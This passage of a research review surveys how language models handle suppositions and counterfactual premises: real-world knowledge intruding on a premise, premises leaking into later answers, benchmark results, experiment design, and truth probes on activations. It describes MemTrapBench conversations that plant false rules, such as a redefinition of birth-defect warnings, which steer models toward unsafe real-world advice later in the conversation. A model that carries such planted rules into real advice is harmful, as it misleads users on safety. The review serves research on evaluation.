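To check whether any fine-tuning would have damaged the stored facts, Yamin and colleagues trained the same kind of model to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions. The model reached 100% accuracy, so the counterfactual task caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. Mixing counterfactual questions into the original training worked much better, with accuracy on even the worst of the three types approaching 100%. Accuracy rose faster when a special marker identified the counterfactual questions. Yamin and colleagues warn that such data can also reduce accuracy on factual questions.

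The small models relied too much on the premise, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 mostly had trouble when it contradicted what they had learned. The researchers propose that training for factual accuracy could explain the difference, but so could the commercial models' much larger size. Fine-tuning also had mixed effects on real models. On irrelevant premises, it helped GPT-4o but hurt the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

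### Valid arguments with false conclusions

The plausibility ordering matters less in formal arguments, because the premises either imply the conclusion or do not. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (first circulated as *If Pigs Could Fly*) uses this to separate errors of logic from intrusion. Its benchmark, CounterLogic, starts from nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half of its sentences get the nesting right and half reverse it, as in "all cats are Siamese". The benchmark places these sentences in nine forms of argument, and the model must judge whether the conclusion follows.

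On CounterLogic and five other datasets, 11 models averaged 72% when the material agreed with what they had learned and 58% when it conflicted. The prompts included instructions to reason only from the premises and ignore factual correctness. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, which suggests that it was not only due to the models losing track of the steps.

The form of the argument made more difference. Models handled "if A, then B; A; therefore B" almost as well with false content as with true content. For "A or B; not A; therefore B", the gap was over 30 percentage points. An example with false content is "pigs are fish or birds; pigs are not fish; therefore pigs are birds". People similarly tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias.

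The paper also tests a remedy called Flag & Reason. The model first answers whether a statement in the problem is true in reality, then solves the problem in a separate turn. This cut the gap from 14 points to 7. Asking for both in a single prompt brought no improvement.

In experiments on supposition, measuring a model's background belief first may itself reduce intrusion, because asking where Paris is before asking the model to suppose that Paris is in Italy resembles the first step of Flag & Reason. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring background beliefs in a separate conversation.

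Negation also caused trouble in an earlier benchmark of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, give an example with three characters:

- Greeny says that Pinky is a knave.
- Bluey says, "I am a knight."
- Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave.

Suppose Pinky is telling the truth. Then Greeny is a knight, so Greeny's statement is true and Pinky is a knave, which contradicts the supposition. The solver has to drop it and conclude that Pinky is lying. Greeny is then a knight, and since Pinky's statement is false, Bluey must be a knight too.

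Llama 3 70B solved 29% of such three-character puzzles, and 60% after seeing eight worked examples, while guessing would solve 13%. With six characters, it solved at most 20%. Weaker models often made errors about what lying implied, while Llama 3 70B's errors were mostly about what follows when a statement is false. These results are dated, since the newest models tested are from early 2024, but they show that a model can accept a supposition and still fail by drawing the wrong conclusions from it.

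### False premises and unfamiliar ones

A counterfactual text is usually unfamiliar as well as false, and unfamiliarity alone might make it harder. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, measured the effect of unfamiliarity with 100 excerpts from Wikipedia articles and 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every excerpt by replacing people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent, so if an article reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented numbers also had to add up.

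All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores, with 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Scores fell most on questions that required inference without arithmetic or dates, typically by around 10 points when the replacements changed the right answer.

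Few of these errors were simple intrusion, where the model gives the real-world answer. On reasoning questions whose answers should have changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong replies matched the real article. A study that counts every wrong answer under a counterfactual premise as intrusion will therefore overestimate intrusion. Researchers can avoid this by checking whether each wrong answer would be right in reality.

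The fully fictitious documents rarely contradict anything a model has learned, because the people and places in them don't exist. To create a conflict, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, leaving real names alongside invented facts. Accuracy was lowest when they replaced about half of the details and partly recovered when they replaced all of them. Suppositions also mix real and altered facts. Supposing that Paris is in Italy leaves the Louvre, the Seine and the rest of Europe as they were, and all of these can prompt the model to answer as if Paris were still in France.

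More reasoning did not remove the gap. Users can set how much OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasons before answering. Its gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

### Supposing that one knows less

Intrusion also appears when a model must answer as someone who knows less than it does. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to suppose it was an earlier date, then asked about later events. One task was to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. The researchers first checked that the model could recall the real price when asked directly. They then counted a forecast as using later knowledge if it came within 3% of that price.

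| Model | Told only the date | Also told not to use later information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% |

Liu and colleagues call this "temporal leakage". It is a form of intrusion, since the later knowledge affects the answer while the premise is in force. It doesn't violate AGM, because "Today is 1 September 2022" is logically compatible with any share price a year later, so an agent who revised by that sentence could keep its belief about the price. The user wants the model to suppose that it lacks the evidence for that belief. The explicit instruction makes this clear, which may be why it helped so much.

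A model that avoids the real price does not necessarily make a sensible forecast. With the instruction, the average gap between GPT-4o's forecasts and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. Gemini's gap rose only from $78 to $85, so a model can leave out later knowledge and still give plausible numbers.

On questions about unpredictable events such as disasters, the models did worse when the supposed date was close to the event. GPT-4o gave the real date in 67% of cases when told to suppose the date was one week before the event, in 34% when it was one month before, and in 12% when it was one year before. However, the prompts asked in the past tense when the event had happened, while telling the model to suppose that it had not happened yet.

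*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studied the same problem with fictional characters. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but it also receives a scene description listing the languages the character knows.

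A character might mention a warehouse by guessing, so Zhang gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang then subtracted the percentage of replies that mention the twin's secret from the percentage that mention the scene's own. For 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech the character could not hear.

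Most of these models had understood the restriction. When Zhang asked them separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where they answered correctly, they still used the secret at a rate of 68 points. One character said it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot. So a model that can state a premise correctly when asked may still fail to apply it.

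The measure fell to zero when the secret was removed from the input and the model received only what the character could observe. This remedy is not available for most suppositions, because nobody can remove the fact that Paris is in France from a model's parameters for one conversation.

### How models understand "if"

Users often state a supposition in a conditional sentence, so a model's answers also depend on how it interprets "if". In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models which inferences from conditionals are valid. On the uncontroversial inferences, the best model scored 89.5% without step-by-step reasoning.

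Most of the models, like people, rejected the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". The inference would be valid if "if A, then B" were true whenever A is false or B is true, as it is in elementary logic. It is also invalid in AGM, because B can belong to K∗A without belonging to K∗(A∧C).

The models were less reliable when one conditional contained another. Suppose only the Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics can win a basketball tournament. The Lakers are far ahead, the Warriors have an outside chance and the Celtics have almost none. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors also probably won't win. But it does not follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will, because the Warriors would then be more likely to win.

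The models that did best on the other inferences all accepted this one when they answered immediately, and most still often accepted it after reasoning step by step. The conditional holds on the supposition that the Warriors lose, but the models treated it as holding outright merely because that supposition was likely.

Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, examined another way in which information can pass out of an "if" clause. They asked 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, to rate how likely certain background facts were after reading sentences such as these:

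- If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit.
- If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit.

According to the linguistic theory behind the study, a listener tends to conclude from the first sentence only that, if Jack is a diver, he has a wetsuit. Liking coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits, so the listener concludes from the second sentence that Sara has one whether or not she likes coffee.

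GPT-5 gave both wetsuits a rating of 6 out of 7. Azin and colleagues take this as a sign that it attended to the words "his" and "her" and ignored the "if" clause. However, in sentences without added context, GPT-5 gave background facts a mean rating of 6.5 when the "if" clause was irrelevant and 5.8 when it was relevant, which is the direction the theory predicts. People's ratings went the other way, so GPT-5 differed from people but did not clearly reason worse.

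Neither study compares indicative with subjunctive suppositions. Holliday and colleagues used mostly indicative sentences, and Azin and colleagues varied the relevance of the "if" clause but not its grammatical mood. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would distinguish "suppose Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy" from "suppose Oswald hadn't".

### Where the older failures have gone

The models in *ExAnte* and *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current systems. Zhang's experiments include models from late 2026, and most of the leading proprietary ones hardly ever produce a character who uses information the character could not know. The table gives the results, in percentage points, when a companion asks what was said.

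| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech the character can't hear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Average of 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

The proprietary models reported the speech in about 99% of replies when the character could understand it, so they did not get their results by refusing to talk. They ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, and raising the setting for Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut its result for unknown languages from 26 points to 3. Most of the open-weight models gained little from reasoning, although Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 points to 18 on speech the character could not hear.

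Some models that did well in one format did worse in another. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B never used unheard speech in one version of the test, but its rate rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. Changing the layout, instructions, character description and question together raised the rate from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point. An experiment on supposition should likewise state its premise in several ways before concluding that a model has no trouble with intrusion.

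These tests have short answers that a program can check. Open-ended questions are harder to score because different plausibility orderings lead to different answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer kept to the premise, covered the main mechanisms and explained how one event led to the next. GPT-5.4's scores correlated well with those of human judges.

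GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Of GPT-5.5's answers that scored below 60, 14.5% departed from the premise, compared with 30% to 39% for the other five models. Gaps in the causal explanation were much more common, affecting 49% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 60% to 70% of the others'.

The scoring may account for part of that fault, since an answer loses points for any causal link it doesn't state, even one most readers would fill in. But if the gaps are real, they need a different remedy from intrusion. If a model describes a world without smartphones but never explains how people would have navigated or paid instead, it has still accepted the premise. In AGM's terms, it has included φ in K∗φ but worked out too few of the consequences.

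## What remains after the hypothetical ends

A model that has applied a premise correctly must also stop applying it when the user drops it. Asking where Paris is before and after the supposition is not enough to check this, because a conversation can change a model's answers even without a supposition. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, put the same questions to 19 model configurations in one continuous chat and in separate chats. When choosing between two patients, the models preferred a random choice 83% of the time in the continuous chat and 64% in separate chats.

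### Measuring leakage

To isolate the effect of a supposition, an experimenter needs two conversations that differ as little as possible in other ways. In one of them, the user supposes that Paris is in Italy, asks a few questions under that premise and ends it with "setting that aside". In the other, which serves as the control, the user and the model talk for just as long about Paris and Italy without supposing anything, and the user closes the topic with the same words. The same test question, q, then follows in both. The leakage is the difference between the two results:

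L(q) = p(a | q, control) − p(a | q, supposition and exit cue)

Here a is the model's ordinary answer, the one it gives most often when the context is empty. L is positive when the supposition has made that answer less likely. The ordinary answer doesn't have to be true. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia should go back to saying Sydney after a supposition about Australia ends.

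The test questions should cover four groups, because leakage in each would suggest a different problem.

| Group | Example | What leakage would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The premise itself | Which country is Paris in? | The model still accepts the premise. |
| Its consequences | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | The model still holds conclusions it drew from the premise. |
| Related but independent facts | Which country is Lyon in? | The model has become less sure of French geography in general. |
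| Unrelated facts | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | The model has become less reliable, or expects trick questions. |

Asking only about the premise could miss a failure. A model might apply "setting that aside" only to the sentence about Paris. It would then place Paris in France again but still place the tower in Italy, because it had stated that conclusion itself.

Some premises concern things the model has no prior belief about, such as the colour of a fictional stranger's coat. In these cases, the experimenter should measure how much more often the model gives the supposed answer (for example, "red") after the hypothetical ends than after the control.

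### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher asks four questions 200 times each in three settings. The control is a conversation about travelling between Paris and Italy. The table shows, with invented numbers, the percentage of runs in which the model gives its ordinary answer.

| Question | Empty context | After the control | After the supposition and exit cue | Leakage (points) |
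|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Paris in? | 99 | 95 | 88 | 7 |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | 99 | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Which country is Lyon in? | 98 | 93 | 92 | 1 |
| At what temperature does water boil? | 99 | 98 | 98 | 0 |

Without the control, the researcher would compare the answers after the supposition with those from the empty context and report a drop of 11 points for Paris and 6 for Lyon. But talking about Paris and Italy, without the supposition, accounts for 4 of the 11 points for Paris and 5 of the 6 for Lyon, so the supposition itself explains little of the apparent leakage to Lyon.

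Sampling noise can also look like leakage. The standard error of the difference between two percentages, each from n runs, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the question about Paris, p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.88 and n is 200, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval for the leakage of about 1.6 to 12.4 points. With only 20 runs per setting, the standard error would be 8.7 points, and a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. For Lyon, the interval is about −4 to 6 points, so the researcher can't tell whether there was a little leakage or none. Distinguishing a leakage of one point from zero would take about 5,500 runs per setting.

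The risk of false positives grows with the number of questions. If a researcher tests 100 questions separately at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has leaked, about five will still appear to show leakage or its opposite.

### What the control should contain

A control conversation is difficult to write. If the user mentions that Paris is in Italy only to call it a mistake, the wording is close to that of the supposition, but the conversation also supplies the right answer. This would raise the baseline and exaggerate the leakage. A conversation about train journeys doesn't reveal the answer, but it never contains the sentence "Paris is in Italy". Supposing something else, such as that Marseille is in Spain, controls for the act of supposing. An experimenter who uses several controls can see whether the result depends on which one is used.

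*Unable to Forget* (2025) shows how to control for length. In its main test, a model reads a long list in which the values of 46 items keep changing, then reports the latest value of each. Accuracy fell as the number of changes increased, but the list also grew longer, so length could have been the cause. Another version of the test therefore kept the list at a fixed length and changed only how many items the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two items and less than 5% of the time with 46. An experimenter studying suppositions could similarly keep the transcript the same length and change only the sentence that contains the premise.

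The model's own replies may also contribute to the leakage. The user's premise begins with "suppose", but the model's statement that the tower is in Italy may not, and both remain in the context. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models were less accurate when they received mathematics problems in pieces over several turns, and deleting their earlier replies from the context recovered part of the loss. In some cases, a detail the model invented in one turn carried over into several later turns and led to a wrong answer. Deleting the model's replies to a supposition while keeping the premise would show how much of the leakage comes from those replies.

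One leaked answer could also cause the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures such carryover by checking whether a behaviour is more likely when it occurred in the previous turn. Suppose a model leaks on 10% of questions overall, but on 40% of those that come straight after a leaked answer. Asking ten questions in one conversation would then provide much less evidence than asking each in a separate copy of that conversation.

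### A false rule and a real question

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to this design. It puts a false rule early in a long conversation and a real-world question at the end. Its 1,050 conversations fall into four categories, and the 200 in the Safety category are the most relevant to supposition. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations from hand-designed examples, and human experts reviewed them.

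For some of the Safety conversations, the researchers told GPT-5.4 to introduce the rule as valid only in an isolated setting, such as a simulation or a game. In these conversations, the assistant acknowledges that the rule contradicts real-world standards and agrees to use it inside the setting. The user then poses difficult problems that depend on the rule, mixed with small unrelated tasks such as drafting emails. Around the fifteenth turn, the assistant writes a report that restates the rule in its own words. At the end, the user asks for urgent real-world advice, using one or two technical terms from the setting without mentioning the setting.

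Wang and colleagues compared how models answered the final question without any history, with the whole conversation in the context window, and with one of four memory systems that store and retrieve parts of the conversation. The table gives the Safety scores as percentages.

| Model | No history | Whole conversation | Four memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.90 | 81.90 | 56.15 to 69.70 |
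| Qwen3-30B | 91.15 | 65.80 | 56.15 to 69.20 |

With the whole conversation in view, Gemini lost 14 points and Qwen about 25. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5, generally for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, although the grading instructions for Safety cover only correctness and relevance. The losses therefore don't measure the percentage of unsafe answers. If the two Safety grades count equally, a fully correct answer with some unnecessary caveats would get 5 for correctness and 3 for relevance, or 80%. A model might even lose marks for warning the user not to apply the simulation's rule in reality. The instructions for writing the simulation conversations include this warning in the ideal answer, but a grader could mark it down as irrelevant.

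Many of the Safety conversations may not contain a supposition. A second set of instructions told GPT-5.4 to present the rule as something like an internal industry standard, not as a game or a setting. Wang and colleagues do not say how many conversations are of each kind, but the Safety example they print in full is of the second kind. A user who claims to work on drug safety says that under a new labelling standard, "teratogenic effects" (birth defects caused by a substance) now means "enhanced developmental plasticity". Twenty-five turns later, the user asks whether a handout for doctors should keep its usual warning against such drugs in pregnancy. Removing the warning would be dangerous, but a model that did so would have accepted a false claim that the user presented as true, which is different from failing to leave a hypothetical.

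The researchers also deliberately left out exit cues such as "ignore previous rules" and "returning to reality", so the model had to infer from the final question that the rule no longer applied. The results therefore can't show what a model would do if the user explicitly ended the supposition. The Safety category has no control conversation of the same length without the false rule, so some of the loss could come from the long technical discussion.

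The memory systems did worse than the whole conversation in seven of the eight comparisons, possibly because a stored summary keeps the rule but omits that it applied only in a simulation. The same could happen when a developer compacts a long conversation. Some of these figures need checking, though, because the two models have identical Safety scores with the memory systems LightMem (69.20 each) and MemOS (56.15 each), which would be a remarkable coincidence.

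### Old instructions in a new task

The benchmark's Task Boundary category does have a control. The category tests whether rules from one task carry over into another. In one conversation, the user sets strict rules for processing the flight logs of industrial drones, including a rigid XML format with a security header and a checksum. After 35 turns about unrelated office tasks, the user asks for the battery voltage in one line of a log "as a simple number". The correct reply is 11.84. The failure the researchers expected is a full XML document with the header and checksum.

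With the whole conversation in context, Gemini's average score in this category fell from 87.08 to 47.01, while Qwen's fell only from 85.76 to 77.00. For some of the questions, Wang and colleagues added a control that kept the task and the relevant history but removed the trap.

| History | Correctness | Format | Average of all four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.87 | 86.33 | 92.29 |
| Without the trap | 97.70 | 89.43 | 94.39 |
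| With the trap | 45.33 | 21.90 | 31.05 |

The history did not lower scores without the trap, so the 63-point loss between the two lower rows comes from the old rules, not the length of the conversation. Measuring leakage requires this comparison. Most of the loss appeared early, with the average score already down to 36.03 when only a quarter of the history was in the context.

The errors probably concern format rather than beliefs, though. In the drone example, the expected failure still contains the right voltage, but in a format the user no longer wants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same subset and gave the answers with the trap 69.52 for correctness, whereas GPT-5.2 gave them 45.33. Both gave very low grades for format. The graders evidently differed on whether to count an answer in the wrong format as incorrect. A test of leakage should therefore score an answer's content separately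 from its style.

### A warning in advance

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent these failures with AdaptiveMem, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. It warns that earlier guidance may be safe only within a scenario, a role-play or a hypothetical. It tells the model to identify the current task from the latest message alone and to keep earlier material only if it is clearly relevant.

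When the models were given the whole conversation, AdaptiveMem raised Gemini's score by 11.8 points and Qwen's by 4.2 on a random sample of 200 conversations from all four categories. Over the full benchmark, the history had lowered Gemini's score by about 24 points and Qwen's by about 11, so the instructions recovered roughly half of the loss for Gemini and two-fifths for Qwen. Gemini gained the most, 14.9 points, when the instructions were combined with LightMem. The researchers do not report the gain for Safety alone.

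AdaptiveMem did not reduce scores on LongMemEval, a standard test of whether a model can use information from long conversations. But it could interfere with a supposition that is still in force, because it instructs the model to prioritize objective truth when earlier context conflicts with the current question. A model that followed this instruction while the user was still supposing that Paris is in Italy might say that the Eiffel Tower is in France. Tests of any remedy for leakage should therefore also check for intrusion, for example by asking the same questions before and after the exit cue.

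### Working from a rule, and only hearing it

A user who supposes something usually asks the model to draw conclusions from the premise. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that drawing those conclusions may affect later answers more than the premise itself does. Each of the 3,500 questions in its benchmark comes after a false rule and some examples of the rule's use. In one, the user claims that the average force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time, and gives three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object whose velocity rises from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, while the correct formula uses the change in velocity and gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons.

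Among answers that matched either rule, the researchers calculated the share that followed the real one. Of the six leading models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share (55.08%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash the lowest (13.56%). A model that answers 24 in this example has relied too much on the user's claim or continued the pattern of the examples, but it hasn't ignored the end of a hypothetical, because the user insists that the theory applies to real objects and never withdraws it.

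In another experiment with the Qwen3 base models, Li and colleagues removed parts of the prompt. Removing the statement of the rule increased the share of real-world answers by 7.53 points on average, while removing the worked examples increased it by 29.83. If suppositions work similarly, a user who says "suppose Paris were in Italy" and moves on may cause little leakage, while one who first asks ten questions under the premise may cause much more. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an experimenter could easily do so by varying the number of questions.

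Li and colleagues also trained models on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the rule applied to the question. In some pairs, for instance, it didn't apply because it was private or hypothetical. The share of real-world answers rose from 20.50% to 43.33% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 24.12% to 36.87% for Qwen3-14B, but didn't change for Qwen3-4B. All of these models also improved at learning from examples that did apply. For the larger models, then, training reduced the use of rules outside their scope without making the models less likely to follow rules within it.

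### Arguing an assigned side

Geng and colleagues had models debate, much as people defend a position for the sake of argument. Each model had to take a side and try to convince another model. The debates shifted 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs and 24.9% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The models also rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. After the debates, GPT-5's ratings had moved an average of 29.2 points from their original values, and Claude's had moved 19.1.

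The debates did not require a model to suppose anything, and they also exposed each model to its opponent's arguments, which may have been enough to cause the shift. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs, more than in the debates. Claude changed 27.2%, close to its result in the debates.

Reading had less effect than debate, with shifts of 13.5% for GPT-5 and 18.4% for Claude, and searching the web for material had even less, at 1.7% and 10.6%. But Geng and colleagues used moral dilemmas and safety questions for the debates and political questions for the reading, so the difference may come partly from the questions. The models' answers also generally shifted more after they read a larger amount of conservative text, which is another reason to make a control conversation as long as the one with the supposition.

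A shift on these subjects is not necessarily a mistake. A good argument about a moral dilemma may give someone a reason to change their mind, whereas supposing that Paris is in Italy gives nobody a reason to believe it. Models are also likely to have less settled views on moral questions than on where Paris is.

Noise may also account for some of the shift. A model that chooses the same side of a question 80% of the time will give two different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases when asked twice. On the agreement scale, a model that starts at 90 and then answers at random will average 50, which counts as a 40-point shift. To interpret such results, a researcher needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing happens between the two questions.

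### Assumptions that the user withdraws

In experiments on corrections, the user tells the model that something no longer holds, which is closer to explicitly ending a hypothetical. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied requests that a model can easily misread. For example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The model adds the technical causes, but the memo still reads as if it were meant to impress a board.

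Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, giving them the same information in different orders. When the clarification came first, Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks and Flash on 55.4%. When the ambiguous request came first, Pro succeeded on 42.8% and Flash on 45.7%. The researchers acknowledge that part of this difference could come from the models giving more weight to whatever they read last.

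The study also measured how often the final answer kept traces of the abandoned interpretation. The average score was 0.256 in coding tasks, about twice the 0.125 in writing tasks. Early assumptions affect the whole structure of a program, so a model that edits its first attempt can easily leave some of them in place. Leakage might likewise be greater when the model has used a supposition to write a plan or a program than when it has used one to answer a short question. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own, so the exact figures are less certain than the difference between the kinds of task.

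Explicitly cancelling the earlier interpretation reduced the traces. This is the nearest published evidence that an exit cue can help, but it differs from ending a hypothetical in two important ways. The model had made the assumption unprompted, and the user replaced it with another one, whereas "Setting that aside" withdraws the premise without replacing it.

*Unable to Forget* gives less encouraging evidence about such phrases. When the models tested gave a wrong value, it was usually one the item had held earlier in the list, often shortly before the latest change. Telling the models to forget the earlier values, or that a new session had begun, improved their accuracy only slightly. In one respect, the task was much harder than leaving a supposition, because an item could have hundreds of outdated values instead of a single false premise. It also tested recall of arbitrary values that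 the models could get only from the list, whereas after a supposition about Paris, a model can rely on what it learned in training.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run the cleanest test of leakage, which would combine an explicit supposition, an explicit exit cue and a matched control. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested a related ability within short passages. It checked whether five models understood that a phrase such as "if cats were vegetarians" implies that real cats are not. Most did not, and relied on individual words instead. GPT-3 did better but still made errors. These models are far behind current ones, and the study did not test conversations in which a user works through a hypothetical with the model and then ends it.

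The missing experiment would vary the exit cue, the wording that ends a supposition, because each way of ending one gives the model different information.

| Ending | What it tells the model | Difficulty for the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is Paris?" | Nothing about the premise | "Italy" may be the right answer, because the supposition may still be in force. |
| "I'm booking a flight. Where is Paris?" | The question is about a real situation | The model has to infer that the premise no longer applies. |
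| "Setting that aside, where is Paris?" | The user has dropped the premise | The model may think that the user is only changing the subject. |
| "That was only hypothetical. Where is Paris really?" | The premise was never a claim about the world | The emphasis may suggest that the user is testing the model. |
| "Paris is in France, of course. Where is Paris?" | The answer | The model can copy it. |

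The effect of a cue is the leakage without it minus the leakage with it. For the question about Paris, the comparison should start from the second ending, since answering "Italy" after the first may not be an error. The Safety conversations in *MemTrapBench* similarly end with a question about a real situation and no explicit cue. If leakage were high after the second ending and close to zero after the third and fourth, models would mainly have trouble noticing that a supposition has ended. If it stayed high after the fourth, they would have trouble setting the premise aside even when the user had made its status clear.

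The last ending is still useful for the other groups of questions, because it reveals where Paris is but not where the Eiffel Tower is. A model that then answers that Paris is in France and the tower is in Italy has corrected the premise but not the conclusion drawn from it.

The experimenter should also vary how the user introduces the premise, writing "suppose Paris were in Italy" in one version and "Paris is now in Italy" in another, and keep the rest of the conversation the same. If a model distinguishes supposing from learning, the premise should influence its answers after the hypothetical ends less in the first version. If the influence were equal in both versions, the word "suppose" would have made no difference to those answers, even if the model had answered every question correctly while the premise applied.

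With 100 test questions, five endings, a control for each ending and 200 runs of every combination, the experiment would need 200,000 short answers per model. The version that asserts the premise could use the same controls, so it would add only 100,000.

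## What changes inside the model

If a model still says that Paris is in Italy after the user has dropped the premise, it may represent that sentence as true, or it may only be giving the answer that the conversation seems to call for. A model may also answer "France" but still partly represent Paris as being in Italy. The debates that Geng and colleagues ran and the false rules in *MemTrapBench* can't show which is happening, because both studies measured what models said. To distinguish what a model represents as true from what it says, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

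### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to tell true statements from false ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect statements, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Italy"), and label each one.
2. Have the model read each statement, and record its activations at one position in the text, often the last word, and in one layer. Layers are the successive stages of a model's computation. The record is a vector h of several thousand numbers.
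3. Find weights w and a constant b that make the score φ(h) = w · h + b positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Check the scores on statements that were not in the training data, preferably about other subjects.
5. Apply the same w and b to the statements of interest.

Because the score is a weighted sum, w defines a direction in the space of activations, and statements further along that direction score higher. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a classifier of this kind separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B. The paper's proposed explanation is that true sentences in training text tend to appear near other true sentences, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking the difference helps a model predict what comes next. If so, a false premise might make a model slightly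 less likely to treat the rest of a conversation as accurate, even on unrelated subjects.

A premise can also change a probe's score without there being an error. When a user supposes that Paris is in Italy, K∗φ contains that sentence, so a high score may reflect only what the model accepts under the premise. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this with pairs of sentences such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The prompt described the first sentence as correct or incorrect, and the probe scored the second.

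A model could accept that description or rely on its own estimate of whether the first sentence is true. In the Llama 2 and OLMo models that Schouten and colleagues tested, the scores generally changed with the premise, but they often also changed when the context should have made no difference, such as when the premise was unrelated. A probe study of supposition therefore needs a matched control conversation, just as a study of answers does.

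### Conversations that reverse the score

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth probe's output over whole conversations. They put yes-or-no questions mainly to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and others were about the topic of the conversation.

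For each question, the researchers inserted "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another, and recorded the activations as the model processed that word. This allowed them to score both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. They then added up the differences over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer, "Yes", as more factual.

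The first version of the probe failed when the user declared that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the probe's margin on new science questions became negative. On ordinary questions, the true answer is also the appropriate one, so the probe could have learned to detect either. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on ordinary and opposite-day conversations together, always labelling the true answer as factual.

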